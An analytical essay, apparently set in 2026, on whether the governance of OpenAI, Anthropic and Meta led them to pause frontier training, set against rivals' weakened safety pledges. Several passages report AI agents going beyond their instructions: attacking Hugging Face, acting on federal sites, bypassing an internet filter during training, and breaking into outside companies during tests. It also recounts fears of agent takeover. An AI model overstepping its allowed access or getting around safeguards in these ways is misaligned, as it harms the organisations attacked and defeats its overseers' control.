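No outside supervisor could stop a frontier lab in 2026, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each held something back. OpenAI and Anthropic have bodies that are supposed to protect a mission from investors, while Mark Zuckerberg alone controls Meta. If those bodies make a difference, OpenAI and Anthropic should have kept safety promises that other companies dropped, or slowed down when others didn't.

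### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote its *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that sets its safeguards for dangerous models. A new clause lets it require weaker safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. To use the clause, OpenAI must confirm that this has happened, announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI's standards can therefore fall toward those of the least careful company. It does not appear to have used the clause.

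Google DeepMind had written a similar condition into its framework two months earlier, warning that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

Anthropic started with a firmer promise. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

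Anthropic loosened the policy in stages. It had promised to define the fourth level, including detailed warning signs, before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections but without having defined those warning signs. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

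On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed the clause that required it to pause, Firstpost reported. Semafor wrote that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. According to GovAI, Anthropic mainly argued that the danger depends on what every developer does, and that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone. That is reasonable in a close race, but a promise to pause matters most when keeping it would hurt the company, and the new policy no longer requires Anthropic to pause in that situation.

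Neither company's unusual structure prevented these changes. OpenAI's nonprofit still had full control in April 2025. Anthropic's board had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before changing the policy, but the trust did not elect a majority of directors until two months after Anthropic dropped the pledge. The trustees may have agreed with the change or objected to it privately.

### What three companies held back in 2026

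Two of the steps in the table concern reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Pretraining is the earlier and more expensive stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data.

| Step | Stated trigger | How long it lasted | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training, August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks for reinforcement learning on models meant for release; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | Preparations for GPT-6 Astra, which launched on 3 September |
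| OpenAI pauses training again, September | Agents that went beyond their instructions | Until it was confident in new safeguards | Sales of existing models |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | It missed its planned October release | Work on other models; GPT-6.2 was out by early December |
| Anthropic pauses some training, summer | Claude's break-ins at three organisations during tests | Several weeks | Other training and sales |
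| Meta delays a Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Unclear | Meta's wider AI programme |
| Anthropic delays pretraining its next model | No incident, by its own account | At least six weeks, from November to January | Smaller-scale research and sales |
| Anthropic holds back the general release of new frontier models, autumn | Inadequate detection of misuse | Until its detection improves | Sales of models already released |

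OpenAI announced the August pause as a temporary slowdown in scaling, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the date the company's largest run restarted. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Greg Brockman later said that OpenAI had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects and moved the engineers to security work.

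Accounts differ on what triggered OpenAI's September pause. Arab News' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* reports that the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites during the summer. In one case, the agents found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes an agent that got around an internet filter during training on 20 September and consulted an outside chatbot. Both incidents may have contributed. OpenAI said it expected to pause again as new problems emerged.

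Days later OpenAI gave up the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that the company's researchers had raised the concerns. Shelving a finished model is stronger evidence of restraint than slowing research, because outsiders can see that the model wasn't released and the company gives up sales it could have made within weeks.

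OpenAI wrote on 30 November that the September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Some evidence supports this. *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), an article on a German investor site, cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion in late November, only slightly higher than two months earlier and almost 20% below the company's target for the quarter. The Journal blamed a muted reception for GPT-6.2, which could have hurt sales with or without a pause. OpenAI has no public share price, so it is hard to see how its investors reacted to the pauses, but they were discussing a new funding round that autumn.

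Anthropic found its summer incidents by reviewing 141,000 test runs. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a company post, announced that Anthropic had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its previous work. Such criteria restrain a company more than a fixed return date would, provided managers don't relax them when the work takes longer than planned.

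Much less is known about Meta's delay. On 5 August the company disclosed that its Muse AI had broken into another company because of a mistake in setting up a security test. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported in mid-September that Zuckerberg had cited the delay while implying that AI companies did not need to slow down together. He could have ordered the delay himself, but it isn't clear whether he did. No movement in Meta's shares can be tied to the delay.

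Neither Google nor xAI seems to have announced a comparable pause. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a security test in May, which Google disclosed in September after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). xAI had less reason to stop because it has no known similar incident.

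OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta presented these steps as decisions by the company or its chief executive. None is known to have said that a trust, a nonprofit committee or independent directors ordered any of the steps.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September, Dario Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the attack on Hugging Face showed how a group of agents could cooperate on something nobody had asked for. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

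He had seen little point in pausing in 2023 because models then were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study these behaviors. He argued that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk if companies used them for that research.

His plan had three steps. Each lab would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with government help where the law required it. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China. Anthropic committed only to the first step on its own.

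Embedded evaluators resemble the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. They would check both how a company trains its models and the finished models, and report incidents. IBTimes Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* describes Anthropic's plan to give them desks, badges, company laptops and roughly the same permissions as its internal risk teams. This access would make it harder for a company to falsely claim that it had paused.

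Sam Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Two days later he wrote that the companies' older safety policies had focused on releasing finished models and neglected what happens during development. According to Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026), OpenAI had started writing an explicit argument for safety before each reinforcement learning run that it expected to add a lot of capability. Microsoft's Satya Nadella also supported slowing down, as long as a few organisations did not control the process.

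Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. These endorsements committed the companies to little, because none included a date, a limit on computing or a model that the company would hold back.

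In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make the dangers worse, but did not want the industry to police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. As the leader, it could benefit from a general slowdown even if Amodei's fears were sincere.

### Ten weeks from the essay to the listing

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that Anthropic's warnings kept coinciding with product launches or fundraising, but concedes that it cannot prove anyone planned this. The launches did not break a promise, because the essay had excluded a halt to training, but they suggest that "pacing" had little effect on the company's products before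 the IPO.

Anthropic made some progress on working with outside evaluators. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, worked inside the company from 12 August, a month before the essay, until 29 October. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Roughly 80% of the increase probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI.

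The report supported Amodei's case for slowing down, and Anthropic let METR publish it two weeks before the IPO. But the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to Tech Trenches. Mowshowitz also writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators are not getting the full employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because both companies want to protect their research secrets.

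In Washington, Anthropic was promoting a weaker law than its public statements might suggest. Tech Trenches describes the draft bill, which Politico reported on 16 October. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to stop a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden some state safety rules, but two days later an Anthropic policy official said the company would revise that part.

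Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus of 26 October that it planned to delay training by more than a month to better protect the new model against theft. It made this choice before it had public shareholders who could object. On listing day, Amodei promised to take as long as safety required and added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" (full message in the Hindustan Times).

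### The delay becomes public

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presented Anthropic's delay as an example for the industry. The company would begin pretraining in January instead of November, or later if it wasn't satisfied by then. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reported that it had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic had also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

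Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, the delay would use up almost half of its lead. At METR's estimated speed, six weeks of progress equals about 12 weeks at the previous year's pace. But even if Anthropic had stopped all development for six weeks, it would still have made as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as in 92 weeks at the old pace. In fact, its smaller-scale research continued.

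Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, nobody may use the model for research on making future models more capable, though safety work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 just 48 days apart. At that pace, under a 60-day rule, a new model could be out of date before Anthropic was allowed to use it to help build a successor. A 14-day wait would take up less than a third of the time between releases.

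The essay also proposes that the law require risk assessments before training, independent testing and embedded evaluators. Regulators could block a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its abilities. OpenAI published a statement the same day proposing limits on how much more intelligent than people AI may become. Neither proposal binds the company that made it or its rivals until a legislature acts.

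Tech Trenches objects that outsiders did not see the original November date or the reasons for choosing it, and will not see when pretraining starts. A false statement in a prospectus would expose Anthropic to lawsuits, so the company probably did postpone something. It is less clear whether it could have started in November. Anthropic expected SpaceX to finish delivering a large amount of computing capacity in December, so waiting until January may have delayed its work by less than the time between the two dates.

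Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise doesn't mean investors welcomed the delay, since they had known about it for five weeks and *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) lists other causes, including speculation about strong November sales and purchases by funds that follow MSCI's indexes. It does show that a chief executive could talk about slowing down 11 days after a record IPO without causing a sell-off. A harder test will come if Anthropic misses its January date while sales are weak.

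Anthropic's earlier delays also depended on Amodei's judgment. In February 2025 its safety staff warned him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help someone make biological weapons. He was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, and competitors were preparing their own launches. He ordered almost a week of extra tests, which found the model less dangerous than feared, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025). In 2026 the company withheld Mythos from general release between February and June, and Amodei later wrote that it had probably lost much of its several-month lead as a result.

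### What do independent safety scores measure?

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. A panel of outside experts assigns the grades based on public documents and the companies' survey answers. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates how well a company identifies, measures and controls risks, based mostly on its published policies. Both organizations released results in July 2025, a year before the first pauses.

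| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2025 | SaferAI, July 2025 | Announced a slowdown in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 35% | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 33% | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C− | 20% | No |
| Meta | D | 22% | Yes, one delayed model |
| xAI | D | 18% | No |

The two companies that scored highest on the Index later announced the most pauses. But the Index is not independent evidence that structure improves conduct, because it partly grades companies on their structure. A company with an unusual board gets credit for the board before anyone knows whether it works. The Future of Life Institute described Anthropic's structure as designed to handle extreme events in humanity's interest. The same edition listed xAI as a Nevada benefit corporation, although xAI had given up that status more than a year earlier.

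SaferAI's score depends less on legal form, but companies score higher if they have detailed written policies. Anthropic did well partly because of a policy whose central promise it removed seven months later. Neither score measures whether a company will keep its commitments when a rival is about to overtake it. Even Anthropic's results were poor in absolute terms.

### Did incidents matter more than boards?

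OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all slowed down after their models broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI had the most serious incident and took the most drastic steps. The attack on Hugging Face can explain why OpenAI paused in August 2026 and not in the spring, but its governance structure cannot, because that had not changed since October 2025.

Google is the main exception because it announced no pause, even though its model also broke into outside companies. A board that protects the company's mission might explain the difference between Google and OpenAI, but so might the scale of the harm. In OpenAI's case, hundreds of agents worked together on the attack, and the victim discovered it. If Amodei is right, no incident at Anthropic prompted the November delay, although he had cited OpenAI's accident as a reason for the whole industry to slow down.

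### A company's position in the race

Google's response to ChatGPT shows how much a company can change while the same people control it. Larry Page and Sergey Brin had the same voting power before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Before the release, Google had kept its own chatbot, LaMDA, from general release, partly because of worries about safety and its reputation. Afterward, its managers declared a "code red", and The New York Times reported in January 2023 that Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept and create a "green lane" for faster ethical reviews. In February, Google announced a chatbot called Bard, whose advertisement contained a factual error, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day.

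Three years later the roles had reversed. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had declared its own "code red" in response to Google's Gemini 3. The declaration came about five weeks after OpenAI finished a restructuring that left its nonprofit in control. The code red didn't necessarily weaken any safeguard, but nonprofit control did not stop OpenAI from treating a rival's product as an emergency.

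By September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic led the race. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a larger lead lets a company be safer, so a delay would hurt either of them less than it would hurt a company trying to catch up. Each also knew that the other was slowing down. Their position could therefore explain the pauses even if their boards had no influence. But they were close to each other, which should have made both reluctant to stop, and Meta delayed a model even though it was behind.

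### Pressure from governments and employees

Some lawmakers wanted the labs to slow down, while President Trump said that America would not be "putting on brakes". His message reached every American lab, so it cannot explain why some paused and others didn't. OpenAI did face special scrutiny after the attack on Hugging Face, including the investigation by California's attorney general, which gave it a reason to appear careful as well as to be careful.

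The companies' lobbying was less cautious than their public statements. A governance structure meant to protect a company's mission evidently doesn't prevent the company from resisting laws that would bind it. According to Axios, Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals in several states for compulsory outside audits. OpenAI responded to such criticism by citing its work on safeguards that governments did not yet require, such as a policy for reporting serious incidents. Anthropic's draft bill would have restricted state rules that its chief executive later defended.

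Employees may have had more influence than politicians. OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns that led it to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had publicly called racing at all costs absurd three weeks earlier. At Anthropic, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned four days before Amodei's first essay, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a manager there, publicly agreed with him about the danger. In November 2023 OpenAI's staff had defeated a board that claimed to be defending the company's mission, but in 2026 some of the most influential employees wanted their companies to be more cautious than they had been.

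Governance structure might have influenced releases by attracting these employees. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks new recruits to give that reason to the companies they turned down. If a public mission attracts researchers who worry about AI, a company will have more people willing to object to a release. But the founders' reputation could attract the same people even without a trust, and OpenAI recruited many of its researchers before its current structure existed.

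### How much can five companies prove?

Suppose structure has no effect and chance decides which three of the five companies in the table slow down. Three of the ten possible groups of three include both OpenAI and Anthropic, so the pattern in the table would appear 30% of the time.

Meta's delay is poorly documented. If it isn't counted, only OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, and chance would pick exactly those two one time in ten. Adding Microsoft, which has no comparable structure and announced no pause, lowers that to one in 15. Researchers usually take such a pattern seriously only if chance would produce it no more than one time in 20, so even the most favourable way of counting falls short.

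These odds overstate the strength of the evidence, because the calculation treats each company's decision as independent. OpenAI and Anthropic watched each other, competed for the same researchers and reacted to the same attack. They also publish more about their internal problems than their rivals do. If Google or xAI quietly postponed a training run in 2026, the delay would be missing from the table.
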